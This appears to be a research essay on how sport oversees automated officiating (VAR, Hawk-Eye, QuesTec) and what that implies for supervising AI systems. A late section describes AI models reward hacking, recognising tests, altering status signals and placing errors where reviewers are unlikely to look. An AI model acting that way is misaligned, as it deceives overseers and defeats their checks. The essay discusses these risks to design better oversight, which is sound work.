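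Earlier research makes this a serious alternative. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which John Charles Bradbury examined QuesTec, a camera system that monitored umpires without overturning their calls. Bradbury found some evidence that monitoring reduced slacking, but emphasised how readily umpires followed the league's instructions.

Calls within a single game are better evidence because the definition of the zone stays the same. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls after a successful challenge with their calls after a failed one. After a review changed a ball to a strike, umpires widened their called zone, mainly at the edge where they had made the mistake (p = 0.014). After a review changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to narrow it, but this could have been chance (p = 0.145).

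The researchers detected neither shift at the start of the umpire's next game, though they could not rule out a small lasting effect. If the effects of corrections fade this quickly, they probably did not accumulate into the change seen over the whole season. The new definition or the constant possibility of a challenge is a more likely cause.

Almog and colleagues cite another 2026 within-game study, by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues, which found that umpires can shift their threshold for calling a strike when the pressure from possible challenges is uneven. This suggests that the prospect of review can influence calls even when the strike zone does not change.

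Some of the umpires' biases also shrank in 2026. Batters who had often been selected for the All-Star Game, an annual match between the league's best players, used to get a smaller called zone, which made it harder for pitchers to get strikes against them, but this advantage narrowed. Umpires still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest at two strikes and no balls, so they remained reluctant to make the call that could end the batter's turn.

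### Does VAR reduce favouritism towards home teams?

Football referees have a well-documented bias towards the home team. They may, for example, show more cards to away players for similar fouls. Crowd noise could influence a referee without the referee noticing, so a video assistant referee (VAR) in a quieter room might correct some of the resulting decisions. Referees might also become less biased if they knew someone was checking them.

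*Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate referee bias on professional football?* (Gasparetto and Loktionov, 2023) compares 2,279 matches in Brazil's top division from the three seasons before VAR and the first three with it. Yellow cards for away teams fell from 2.55 to 2.30 a match, while those for home teams rose slightly, from 2.16 to 2.24, so the gap shrank from 0.39 cards a match to 0.06. Red cards showed no clear change.

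VAR is not an obvious explanation for this, because a VAR could not review ordinary yellow cards. Any effect must have been indirect. For instance, referees may have become more careful in general because other officials were watching them. The pandemic also forced Brazilian clubs to play in empty stadiums for almost one and a half of the three seasons with VAR. Gasparetto and Loktionov acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of VAR from that of empty stadiums. An analysis of 2019 alone, when VAR was in use and crowds still attended, could begin to separate them.

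Studies that ended before the pandemic avoid this problem. *Monitoring experts* (Holder, Ehrmann and König, 2021) examined Germany's and Italy's top divisions for two seasons before VAR and two after. Before VAR, home teams had an advantage in penalties, red cards and added time, and it only partly decreased afterwards.

Abbate, Cross and Uhrig (2025), in *Video assistant referee and home field advantage*, used data from the top leagues of 16 countries between 2009 and 2019. The leagues adopted VAR at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison in one country, because a change that affected all the leagues in the same year is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of VAR. They found that VAR had a negligible effect on home advantage, although offsides and yellow cards decreased.

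Home advantage measures more than referee bias. It also reflects the home team's familiarity with the stadium and the away team's travel, neither of which a VAR can change. Referees could therefore become somewhat fairer without much effect on results.

VAR also corrects only a small share of decisions. Holder and colleagues cite the German football association's count of 82 wrong decisions that VAR prevented in the 306 matches of the 2018–19 season, or about one every four matches. Referees made many more decisions about ordinary fouls, yellow cards and added time without review. *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction of home advantages and referee bias?* found that referees in Turkey's top division still favoured home teams after VAR arrived, and suggests that such minor decisions could preserve the bias.

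VAR therefore seems to have little effect on favouritism, and the large change in Brazil is weak evidence against this. Reviewing a few serious decisions can correct important mistakes while leaving most of a referee's habits unchanged.

### When the machine gives its answer first

In all these cases, officials had to decide before a machine or video official could correct them, so they kept practising and risked a public mistake if they relaxed. Officials who see the machine's answer before deciding are in a different position.

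Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied baseball umpires who worked with such a system and later worked without it. Some minor leagues began using automated ball and strike calls in 2021 and 2022, before the major leagues introduced challenges, and umpires moved between leagues with and without the system. Cho compared changes in these umpires' accuracy with changes among umpires who had never had the system's help, using more than 62,000 games from 2017 to 2023.

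The umpires' accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points while the system was helping them. After they lost that help, their accuracy fell to 2.0 points below its original level, and 3.7 points below on pitches harder to judge. The 2.0-point drop is about the difference between a median umpire and one near the bottom 5%. The most skilled umpires lost 4.7 points, while the less skilled lost a statistically insignificant 0.9.

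Umpires' accuracy recovered slowly after a full season with the system. It was 3.6 points below its original level in the first game back, 1.7 points below by mid-season and still 1.0 point below at the end.

Lack of practice does not seem to explain all of this. Minor-league umpires lost a year of work when the pandemic cancelled their 2020 season. In their first month back, their accuracy fell by only about 0.8 points relative to major-league umpires, who had worked a shortened season. The comparison is rough because it involves different umpires and covers a month instead of a single game, but it suggests that a season of following the machine reduced accuracy more than a season off.

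Cho also found a change at first base, where an umpire judges whether a runner reached the base in time. Umpires who had worked with the system faced about 0.1 more replay requests a game there, an increase of 44%, and all of the increase came from calls that the replay overturned. This is some evidence against the possibility that umpires had not lost skill but had learned the machine's strike zone, and so seemed less accurate when Cho measured them against a different zone.

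A different strike zone cannot explain those mistakes. However, the automated system did not make calls at first base, so these umpires should have kept practising that skill. Perhaps the habit of relying on a machine carried over to other decisions, or perhaps these umpires differed from the others in a way the comparison missed.

Cho's results are compatible with those from tennis. Tennis officials still had to judge every ball themselves, and their overall accuracy did not clearly decline. Baseball umpires who received the answer first became less accurate when they had to work alone. The order in which the person and the machine decide may therefore matter more than whether a machine is involved, though the two studies also differ in sport, period and method.

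Umpires also lost more accuracy after several games in a row with automated calls than after one. In 2023, the top minor leagues alternated between periods with and without the system. An umpire's accuracy without it was about 0.3 points lower after one game with it, 1.2 points lower after two in a row, and 1.0 points lower after three. Leagues could limit the loss by scheduling unassisted games often, although those games would have more wrong calls. They could also have umpires record their own call before hearing the machine's, which would preserve some practice while still using the more accurate call.

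Live line calling in tennis creates the same risk for chair umpires, several of whom told Open Court that they had lost the habit of overruling calls. Nobody has measured this as Cho did for baseball. Researchers could do so at the French Open, which still uses line judges, while the tour events before it use live calling. They could check whether chair umpires who had recently worked with live calling missed more of the line judges' mistakes than those who had not.

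## Who is responsible when a shared decision is wrong?

If a line-calling system misses a ball and an out-of-practice chair umpire misses it too, several parties have contributed to the mistake. They may include the operator, the supplier, the umpire and the tournament that chose to play without line judges. The organisers usually name a cause and apologise, but they often don't say who had the authority to prevent the mistake, who owes the players an explanation or who bears the loss.

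The party that causes a mistake may not be the one that could have prevented it, owes an explanation for it or bears the loss. When Luis Díaz's goal for Liverpool stayed disallowed in 2023, the VAR caused the mistake by sending the wrong message. PGMOL could have prevented it by requiring clearer wording, and the IFAB could have let officials correct it just after the restart. PGMOL owed the explanation, and Liverpool bore most of the loss.

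The loss can even fall on a team that was not playing. Aston Villa drew 0–0 with Sheffield United in 2020 because goal-line technology missed a goal, and Villa later avoided relegation by one point. If Villa had lost that match 1–0 and every other result had stayed the same, Bournemouth would have survived instead on goal difference. Villa might have equalised if the goal had counted. Either way, Bournemouth could not influence the match or challenge its result.

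### Who answered for each mistake

| Incident | Who answered for it | Cause they named | What the harmed side got back | What stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-League final, 2018 | Organiser | Software failure | Nothing | Melbourne Victory's goal and title |
| Villa Park, 2020 | Supplier | Players blocked the cameras | Nothing | 0–0 draw |
| Díaz's goal, 2023 | Refereeing body | VAR lost concentration | Nothing | Tottenham's win |
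| Rossouw's lbw, 2024 | Supplier | Operator aired wrong data | Nothing | Quetta's win |
| Wimbledon's missed call, 2025 | Organiser | Operator switched off tracking | A replayed point | The match result |
| King's goal for Fulham, 2025 | Refereeing body | "Misjudgement" | Nothing | Chelsea's win |
| Carey's edge, 2025 | Supplier | Operator chose wrong microphone | One review | The not-out decision |
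| Haaland's goal, 2026 | Refereeing body | VAR overlooked Fernández's effect | Nothing | Manchester City's win |

In the two cases where the harmed side received a remedy, it helped little. Pavlyuchenkova replayed the point at Wimbledon but lost it. England got an extra review, but the 34 runs that Carey added after the mistake still counted.

### What "human error" leaves out

The All England Club and PGMOL both blamed "human error". This was accurate, since someone switched off the tracking at Wimbledon and the VAR at Tottenham said "check complete". The phrase also reassures people that the equipment works, which matters to an organisation that plans to keep using it. But it does not explain why one person's mistake was enough to deprive a player of a point or a team of a goal.

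The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasted blaming a careless person with examining why the defences around that person failed. Wimbledon and PGMOL both blamed a person, but their remedies also addressed the defences. Wimbledon removed the manual switch, and PGMOL promised a new protocol for how VARs and referees talk to each other. They would have had little reason to change the system if its design had played no part in the errors.

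Slips also happen at a predictable rate, which the phrase obscures. Suppose VARs send ten important messages a match, or 3,800 a season, and get one in 10,000 badly wrong. Even if every VAR is competent, the league should expect such a mistake about every 2.6 years. If a readback caught nine in ten of these mistakes, one would get through about every 26 years. These rates are invented, but they show why adding a check may do more than replacing the person who slipped.

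The technology is hard to separate from the people, because a VAR is an official and the rules that the VAR follows are part of the system. Commentators still try to separate them, as Sports Mole did with the headline *VAR is not the problem, English officials are* (2026) after Arsenal and Manchester City drew 2–2 in November 2026. The Premier League (2026) instructs VARs in its handbook for the season to apply a high threshold before they intervene. Of the 25 VAR errors in 2025–26, 20 were missed interventions, according to BBC figures on Adom Online. An individual VAR made each of those mistakes, but the league's choice of threshold probably made mistakes of this kind more likely.

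### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can take the blame for the failures of an automated system that they barely control. Elish, an anthropologist, took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

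One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators believed the valve was shut, and much of the blame fell on them.

Sport fits this pattern only if a person had little control over the failure and still received most of the blame. Nico Helwerth, the chair umpire at Wimbledon, had little control because nobody told him that tracking was off, although he could still have called the ball out, as he had done twice in that game. But the club officially blamed the operator, not him.

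The operator is a closer fit. They switched off the tracking, but someone else had designed a control that allowed this during a match and gave the umpire no effective warning. The club did not name the operator, which protected them from abuse but also meant the public never heard their account, including whether the software had asked for confirmation.

The VAR at Tottenham, Darren England, had full control over what he told the referee, so he deserved some of the blame. He and his assistant, Dan Cook, did not control the rule that stopped them from correcting the mistake seconds later. PGMOL said in a statement published by the Premier League that it had removed both men from their remaining matches in that round and given them none in the next. PGMOL also changed its procedures, so the two men did not take all the blame.

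Earlier that season, PGMOL had left three officials out of the next round of matches after they failed to award Wolverhampton Wanderers a clear stoppage-time penalty at Manchester United. Front Office Sports named them as referee Simon Hooper, VAR Michael Salisbury and assistant VAR Richard West. This was not a moral crumple zone, because no machine had failed and Hooper and Salisbury each had the power to act. But West missed the round too, even though an assistant VAR can only advise the VAR. If PGMOL aimed to match the consequence to each person's control, it should have treated West more leniently, unless he had made the mistake worse.

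The referee formally makes the final decision but does not always have much control in practice. Adom Online reports that in 2025–26 referees rejected the VAR's advice four times, and the league's review panel thought they were right twice. They also accepted wrong advice three times, so they stopped two of five mistaken interventions. Over four seasons, they stopped nine of 33. These numbers are small and include any factual reviews in which the referee did not go to the screen. Referees seem to stop some of the VAR's mistakes, but not enough for the league to hold them solely responsible for the outcome.

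Three of the incidents seem to contradict Elish's account, because the supplier took the blame. Hawk-Eye apologised for the missed goal at Villa Park and admitted its mistake in Lahore, and BBG Sports took full responsibility for the Carey decision. Neither company blamed the match officials who had relied on the faulty output.

Sport may make such admissions easier. Replays had already shown the goal at Villa Park and cast doubt on the ball path in Lahore, and Carey had said he might have touched the ball. The result also stood each time, so the supplier did not have to undo anything after admitting fault. A company facing a large claim for damages might be slower to admit fault.

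In both cricket cases, however, the supplier traced the mistake to one of its operators. BBG accepted responsibility as a company, but its explanation suggested that the product worked and a person had used it wrongly. The pattern Elish describes may therefore still apply, with the blame shifted from the umpire to a technician inside the company. To rule this out, BBG would have to say whether its software showed which microphone was in use and why nobody else checked it.

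### Why results stand

Under football's Laws of the Game, the referee's decisions on the facts of play are final, including whether a goal was scored and the result of the match. Similarly, under the VAR protocol, a match normally remains valid even if the VAR or goal-line technology malfunctions, the VAR makes a wrong decision, or nobody reviews an incident.

Premier League matches can also continue without VAR. During the 2024–25 season, a fire alarm at the VAR hub briefly left one match without it. According to the Premier League, the referee told both captains, the fourth official told both managers, and the league told the public. So the league tries to provide VAR but does not guarantee it, and a club cannot overturn a result because VAR was unavailable.

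The other sports have similar rules. When tennis officials discover they have applied a rule wrongly, the points already played normally stand. A cricket umpire's decision is final unless the umpire changes it promptly.

Football sometimes treats a misapplied law differently from a misjudged fact. In a 2005 World Cup qualifier, Uzbekistan scored a penalty against Bahrain, but one of their players had entered the penalty area too early. The referee should have ordered a retake, but he gave Bahrain a free kick. Uzbekistan won 1–0, and FIFA annulled the result and ordered a replay. Uzbekistan drew the replay and went out on away goals after the second leg, so the correction left them worse off, even though they were the team the mistake had harmed.

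After the Díaz decision, Liverpool's manager, Jürgen Klopp, argued for a replay. He had a reasonable case, because everyone agreed that the goal was good and the VAR had established this before play restarted. A competition could limit replays to cases like this, where officials reached the right answer but failed to apply it. That would exclude most disputes about fouls and handballs.

But a replay would have taken a win from Tottenham, who had done nothing wrong, and starting again at 0–0 would not have given Liverpool their goal back. Officials could not add the goal to the final score either, because both teams would have played differently if it had counted.

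A broader right to have matches replayed would also be hard to manage. There were 25 VAR errors in 2025–26, about one for every 15 matches, so the league might have had to arrange up to 25 extra matches. Losing clubs would have a strong reason to search for mistakes, and other clubs would not know for weeks how many points their rivals had.

It therefore makes sense for results to be final, but not every consequence of a decision has to be. Football already separates a player's suspension from the score. According to Adom Online, clubs successfully appealed against four wrongful red cards in 2024–25, a record. The players still missed the rest of those matches, but an appeal could spare them from missing later ones. The match referee at Adelaide likewise gave England back their review without changing anything that had happened on the field.

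A league could also compensate a club with money, perhaps from a fund that the refereeing body and suppliers pay into. This would give the organisations best able to prevent mistakes a reason to spend more on preventing them. However, nobody can say exactly what a disallowed goal was worth, and an organisation that has to pay for each mistake it admits may admit fewer. A fixed insurance pool would be less likely to discourage admissions, because contributions would not rise with each one.

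### The missing picture in Qatar v Switzerland

People can deserve an explanation even when the decision was right. At the 2026 World Cup, Switzerland's Remo Freuler won a penalty against Qatar after the goalkeeper brought him down. Television replays seemed to show Freuler offside, but the VAR did not recommend a change. Breel Embolo scored the penalty, and the match ended 1–1.

FIFA had scanned all 1,248 players at the tournament so that its offside system could produce accurate 3D animations. Viewers expected one, but none appeared. At half-time, about half an hour after the penalty, the television pundit Gary Neville was still asking why FIFA would not show the evidence and called it "a dictatorship", according to FourFourTwo's *FIFA statement confirms cause of 'distrustful' VAR error in Switzerland vs Qatar*.

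In a statement quoted in Prokerala's *FIFA issues clarification on VAR controversy during Switzerland vs Qatar World Cup* (2026), FIFA later said that "a brief technical outage" had prevented the system from generating the graphic but had not affected the VAR's work. The VAR's lines had not shown Freuler offside in either of the two situations before the penalty.

If FIFA's account is correct, the officials had the evidence they needed and only the public lacked it. In that case, Neville was wrong to assume that FIFA was deliberately hiding the graphic, but he could not have known this during the match. Herald Business' *Neville calls FIFA's refusal to release review footage 'dictatorship'* reported that fellow pundit Ian Wright called it "an unbelievable scandal". The Swiss newspaper Blick conceded that the replays had not settled the question.

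A missing graphic is ambiguous, much like silence from a line-calling system. The animation might have failed, FIFA might have chosen not to show it, or the evidence might not have supported the decision. The refereeing analyst Christina Unkel said that FIFA usually showed these replays only when the referee's decision changed, so the graphic might also have been missing because the decision had not changed.

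FIFA could have removed most of the suspicion by showing a short message on the screen saying that the graphic had failed and that the VAR had checked Freuler's position by other means. The Premier League did something similar during the fire alarm, when it promptly told people that VAR was not working. FIFA could also have shown a still picture of the VAR's lines, so that viewers could check at least part of the decision themselves rather than having to trust FIFA's message.

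For the 2026–27 season, the Premier League promises to show its own offside graphics on stadium screens and on television. If the system has trouble, for instance because several players block the view of the ball, the VAR can draw the lines by hand. The league could also show those lines to the public as a backup.

### What the public may hear

Recordings can show more clearly than a statement how a mistake happened. PGMOL blamed the Díaz decision on a lapse of concentration, but the audio it released also showed weaknesses in the procedure.

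The Premier League is releasing more information about refereeing in 2026–27, according to Ghanaian Times' *Premier League to publish verdicts on referee, VAR decisions*. The league publishes its review panel's full verdicts and selected quotations from referees and VARs. Broadcasters may also use sound from the referee's camera, including conversations with players, once or twice in each round. They cannot use it live, and the recordings exclude everything the referee and VAR say to each other.

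The IFAB does not allow competitions to broadcast VAR discussions live. Officials might speak less freely if millions were listening, and a passing doubt could sound like incompetence. But cricket already broadcasts its third umpires' reasoning. The IFAB could test how live broadcasts affect football officials in a few competitions before deciding whether to change the rule.

Releasing recordings later would avoid most of the pressure on officials during the match. But the Premier League chooses which quotations would help explain a decision, so it could leave out the most embarrassing ones. It could instead release the full recording whenever the panel finds a VAR error, which would mean about two recordings every three rounds at the 2025–26 rate.

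More openness may also expose officials to abuse, as Katy Bourne, a brand protection specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, warned in the firm's *Referees abuse risk attaches to greater VAR transparency, experts warn*. The firm sells a tool for monitoring online abuse, so it has an interest in the warning, but the risk is real. In the Premier League's *'Other leagues in the world look up to our referees'* (2025), Tony Scholes, the league's chief football officer, spoke about the abuse that referee Michael Oliver had received. Bourne's colleague Dom White pointed out that explanations can also reduce the speculation that leads to abuse.

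As a partial compromise, the panel's published documents list the lead official by role instead of by name. This directs attention to the decision, though anyone can look up who refereed the match.

### Has publishing the verdicts changed anything?

The clubs created the Key Match Incidents (KMI) Panel in 2022 so that the refereeing body would no longer control performance statistics. The panel's full verdicts were private until 2026–27, although clubs often leaked them. The league now publishes them one week after each meeting.

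The counts from earlier seasons provide a baseline. The figures for the first 23 rounds come from the Premier League, as do the full-season totals for 2023–24 and 2024–25, which appear in its *What's new in 2025/26*. The other figures are the BBC's, taken from Adom Online.

| Season | VAR errors in first 23 rounds | VAR errors in full season | Missed interventions | Wrong interventions | Right advice that the referee rejected |
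|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 25 | 38 | 27 | 11 | 0 |
| 2023–24 | 20 | 31 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 2024–25 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025–26 | – | 25 | 20 | 3 | 2 |

Using the figure of 42 gives 35 errors for 2022–23 instead of 38. With either total, the fall to 18 over two seasons is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the later rise to 25. All of these seasons came before weekly publication, so officials were able to make fewer mistakes without it.

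The totals also count only failures of VAR. In 2025–26 the panel found 29 other mistakes that fell below the threshold for VAR to intervene, as well as nine missed second yellow cards and three that were wrongly shown. Adding these to the VAR errors gives 66 uncorrected errors, up 8% from 61 the season before, while VAR errors alone rose by 39%.

Publication lets outsiders notice such differences. For the second round of 2026–27, the Premier League reported that 76% of 21 refereeing decisions were correct on the field and 90% were correct after VAR, which would leave two wrong. But the full verdicts seem to include four wrong refereeing decisions that nobody changed.

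The league probably counted two of them as correct outcomes because the panel thought the VAR was right not to intervene. These were the penalty against Alisson and the penalty that Brentford's Kevin Schade did not get. If the league had counted them as wrong, the figure after VAR would have been 81%. The 90% is a fair measure of whether VARs followed their instructions, but it overstates how many decisions the panel thought were right.

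The panel has also publicly recorded several serious mistakes. It unanimously criticised the VAR's intervention over Haaland's goal, and in November it found that Liverpool should have had a penalty against Arsenal when Jurriën Timber pulled back Alexander Isak, as Babalola reported. The affected club gets public confirmation that it was right to complain, but it does not get any points.

This has not ended suspicion. After the 2–2 draw with Arsenal, Manchester City demanded an explanation for a possible handball by Viktor Gyökeres, according to VnExpress' *20 quyết định gây tranh cãi của trọng tài Ngoại hạng Anh* (2026), which also relays the Daily Mail's list of 20 disputed decisions from the season. Winter (2026), in *The Premier League have to step in amid Manchester City refereeing conspiracies*, argued that the calls against City resulted from human error and were not part of a wider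 pattern.

The panel's verdicts allow a rough test of this for the previous season, 2025–26. Of the 66 mistakes, four helped City and four hurt them. Arsenal and Chelsea each had five more mistakes help them than hurt them, while Leeds were hurt by four and helped by none. Some suspicious-looking gaps like these would appear even if a coin toss decided which team each mistake helped.

To check this, we can square each club's net score and add the squares. If a coin toss decided which club each mistake helped, the expected total would be 132, because each of the 66 mistakes involves two clubs. The actual total was 118, so the gaps between clubs were no larger than we would expect from chance. This does not rule out a small bias or one the panel shared, and it cannot settle a complaint about 2026–27. But it is better evidence for Winter's explanation than a general statement that officials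 are honest.

It is too early to tell whether publication makes officials more accurate. Panellists may vote differently now that clubs and supporters can read the results, so the number of recorded errors could change even if officiating doesn't. The league could check for this by giving the current panel some clips from earlier seasons, mixed in with new ones, and comparing its votes with the private verdicts reached at the time.

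## Which of these lessons hold for people supervising AI systems?

People who supervise AI systems mostly do four jobs. They approve actions proposed by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing files or sending messages. They also check samples of finished work, hear appeals from people who think a decision was wrong, and stop the system when something goes wrong. Officials in sport do all four. A football referee accepts or rejects the VAR's advice, auditors compare tennis bounces with video, a third umpire answers a team's request for a review, and a chair umpire halts the match when live line calling fails.

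These jobs need different information. Someone approving an action may have a few seconds to understand it, while an auditor can spend an hour on one case but sees it too late to prevent harm. A promise that "a human is in the loop" means little until the organisation explains which job the human has.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. Suppliers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice when they behave abnormally and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

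On automation bias, the article only requires the supplier to help people stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, and this awareness does not stop them from doing so. The VAR at Villa Park presumably knew that goal-line technology could fail, but he still didn't look at the replay.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because reviewers who follow one another's reasoning tend to miss the same things, as they did at Old Trafford.

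None of this is binding yet. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the new date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the requirements that the amendment was meant to delay.

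Article 14 also leaves out much of what sport's rulebooks specify. It sets no deadline for the system to stop and no standard of evidence for a person to reverse a decision. Technical standards may later fill some of these gaps. Until then, an organisation could satisfy much of the article's wording by giving its staff a stop button and the right to override, without telling them when to use either.

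### How people behave when they supervise AI

Coding agents provide some of the best figures on how often people approve an AI system's requests. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs certain commands or changes files. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

That figure has the same weakness as the rate at which referees accept a VAR's advice. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do harm. If users approve 93% of the 1,000, they reject 70. Those 70 could include all 20 harmful requests or none of them, and the approval rate would be the same. To learn whether approval protects anyone, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful requests users approve.

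Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Experienced users may therefore be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. This could be a sensible use of their attention when they can undo the agent's mistakes, but if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, interrupting it a minute later is too late. The figures also do not show why users interrupted, and people who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may differ from those who give up early.

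Working with AI can weaken the skill that a supervisor needs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres adopted the software and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

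The 95% range for the fall is about 2 to 11 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. The result is more convincing alongside Cho's finding that baseball umpires became less accurate after a period of automated calls, because the two studies found declines in very different tasks.

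Supervisors may also follow or reject a machine's advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Among the recent studies that Almog and colleagues review, Albright (2026) found that recommendations of leniency changed judges' bail decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. One possible reason is that judges who follow a recommendation are blamed less if the decision turns out badly. By contrast, two 2025 experiments by Almog found that people sometimes disregarded AI recommendations because of how they would look to others, and that workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see that they relied on it.

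Recording every override could bias how an organisation's staff make decisions. Staff will tend to approve the system's decisions if managers question each override, and will override too much if managers treat overrides as proof of independent thought. Managers should instead check whether each decision was right, including those where the supervisor agreed with the system.

Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), also in that review, found that people can make better decisions when an AI risk score is less detailed. Cricket similarly reduces a predicted ball path to "Hitting", "Umpire's Call" or "Missing". Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people may adjust too little when their own information changes in value relative to the machine's advice. An official would make this mistake by trusting goal-line technology as much in a crowded goalmouth as in an open one.

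The evidence that explanations from an AI system reduce overreliance on it is poor. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. They also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overreliance by making people think about the problem for themselves. That result supports having supervisors record a view before they see the system's answer, though they will take longer over each case.

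### Where the comparison with sport holds and where it breaks down

The lessons from sport apply best when an AI system makes separate decisions that somebody can check later. Software that reads the total from an invoice resembles electronic line calling because each output is right or wrong, and anyone with the invoice can tell which. An organisation can therefore count the mistakes and see whether they are becoming more common.

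For other decisions, nobody ever learns the right answer. A lender sees which of its borrowers fail to repay, but never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. To estimate how many of its rejections are mistakes, it could lend to a small random share of the applicants its system rejects and accept the losses.

If a question calls for judgement, such as whether a summary is fair, there may be no fact to discover. Football's review panel is a better model for these questions than ball tracking, preferably with members who vote before they hear one another. Separating facts from judgements still helps, because someone can check the facts. But a single accuracy rate for such a system would be misleading.

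A busy AI system can produce 10,000 decisions in a day. The Premier League's panel assessed 27 decisions from the second round of the 2026–27 season, and at that pace it would need almost ten seasons to assess 10,000. Any procedure in which a person looks at every decision will fail at this scale or become a formality. Random audits still work because the effort they take hardly depends on the total number of decisions. Reviewers can learn almost as much about a million decisions from a sample of 300 as they can about 10,000. Status signals still work too, and software can do many of the readbacks between programs.

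A supervisor may also know less than the system. Tennis umpires cannot locate a ball as precisely as Hawk-Eye can, but they know what makes a ball in or out. Someone reading several thousand lines of code written by an AI system may be unable to tell whether its design has a serious flaw. Cricket's practice of protecting the umpire's original decision does not carry over here, because a person's opinion deserves extra weight only when it is likely to be right.

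The case for an independent sensor is stronger in AI oversight than in sport. A supervisor who cannot judge the code can run it on tests that the AI system did not write, just as a third umpire who cannot hear an edge can look for a deflection. The case for giving supervisors the authority to stop the system also holds. A supervisor can see that two sources contradict each other without knowing the right answer, and that is enough reason to pause the system when a pause would cause little disruption.

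The comparison is weakest for systems that behave differently when people are watching. Hawk-Eye has no aims, and its cameras work the same way whether or not an auditor will examine the match. Training teaches an AI model to do whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what its developers wanted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists this problem, known as reward hacking, alongside deception and unauthorised access as risks that will grow as models become more capable.

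Players are a better comparison than cameras for such a system. They look to the dressing room for advice or request a review to rest their defenders, so rule-makers have to assume that someone will use any gap in the rules. For AI, this affects how an organisation applies each lesson:

- Random audits are still useful if the organisation draws the sample from real work, after the system has acted. A model that could recognise a test might do well on it and badly elsewhere.
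- A status signal has to come from equipment that the model cannot alter.
- Estimates that treat mistakes as accidents no longer hold, because a system with aims might make its errors where reviewers are least likely to look or to understand them.

### An agency that decides 10,000 claims a day

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a day. It reads each application, looks up the applicant's income and household, applies the rules, and grants or refuses the claim. These decisions are separate and mostly checkable, so the lessons from sport should apply. But there are far too many for people to check every one. If an officer takes 15 minutes to decide a claim, 10,000 claims would need 2,500 hours a day, or about 357 officers working seven hours each. Suppose also that 1% of the system's decisions, or 100 a day, are wrong. All these figures are illustrative.

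The most worrying silent failure is a database that stops responding. If the software reads a missing income record as zero income, it will grant claims that it should refuse, and each decision will look normal. Every component, such as the document reader or the link to the income database, should therefore send a status signal each minute. Once an hour, the system should also process an invented claim with a known answer, because a running component can still produce errors. If a signal is missing or the answer is wrong, the software holds the claims that depend on that component and alerts a duty officer.

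At 1,000 claims an hour, a ten-minute fault would delay about 167 claims. This is a modest drawback, but a duty officer who receives 20 alerts a day, almost all for faults that fix themselves, may start to dismiss them. The software could hold claims at once but call the officer only if the fault lasts more than five minutes.

When a claim goes to an officer, the message should name the decision under review, the finding and the proposed ruling. It might read: "Refused for income above the limit. Payslips show income below the limit. Proposed ruling: grant." The officer then types "grant" or "refuse". A button marked "approve" would repeat the problem with "check complete" at Tottenham, because one officer could press it to approve the claim and another to approve the refusal. Before sending the letter, the software shows the change from refusal to grant and asks the officer to confirm it.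 This adds perhaps 20 seconds to each case. Officers may eventually confirm without reading, so the agency should occasionally insert a message with a deliberate contradiction and see who notices.

Payslips can establish an applicant's income, but someone has to judge whether two people live together as a couple, or whether an applicant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Suppose another 500 claims a day involve such a judgement. The system would collect the evidence and report the facts, and an officer would record an answer before seeing any recommendation. This would take 125 hours of staff time a day, more than any other part of the design, which gives managers a reason to redefine judgements as facts. They might decide, for example, that two people who share an address are a couple, which is as tempting a shortcut as treating "no touch" as the end of an offside check.

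### When to refuse, and when to overrule the system

The threshold for refusing an uncertain claim should depend on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose wrongly refusing someone does four times as much harm as wrongly paying someone. If *p* is the chance that the applicant is ineligible, refusing has an expected harm of 4 × (1 − *p*) and paying has an expected harm of *p*. Refusing is better only if *p* is more than 0.8. Where the law sets the standard of proof, the agency has to use that instead.

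Under this rule, the agency would pay more people by mistake than if it refused whenever *p* was above 0.5, and it might make more errors in total. As in tennis, the mix of errors matters as well as the number, so the agency should report wrong refusals and wrong payments separately.

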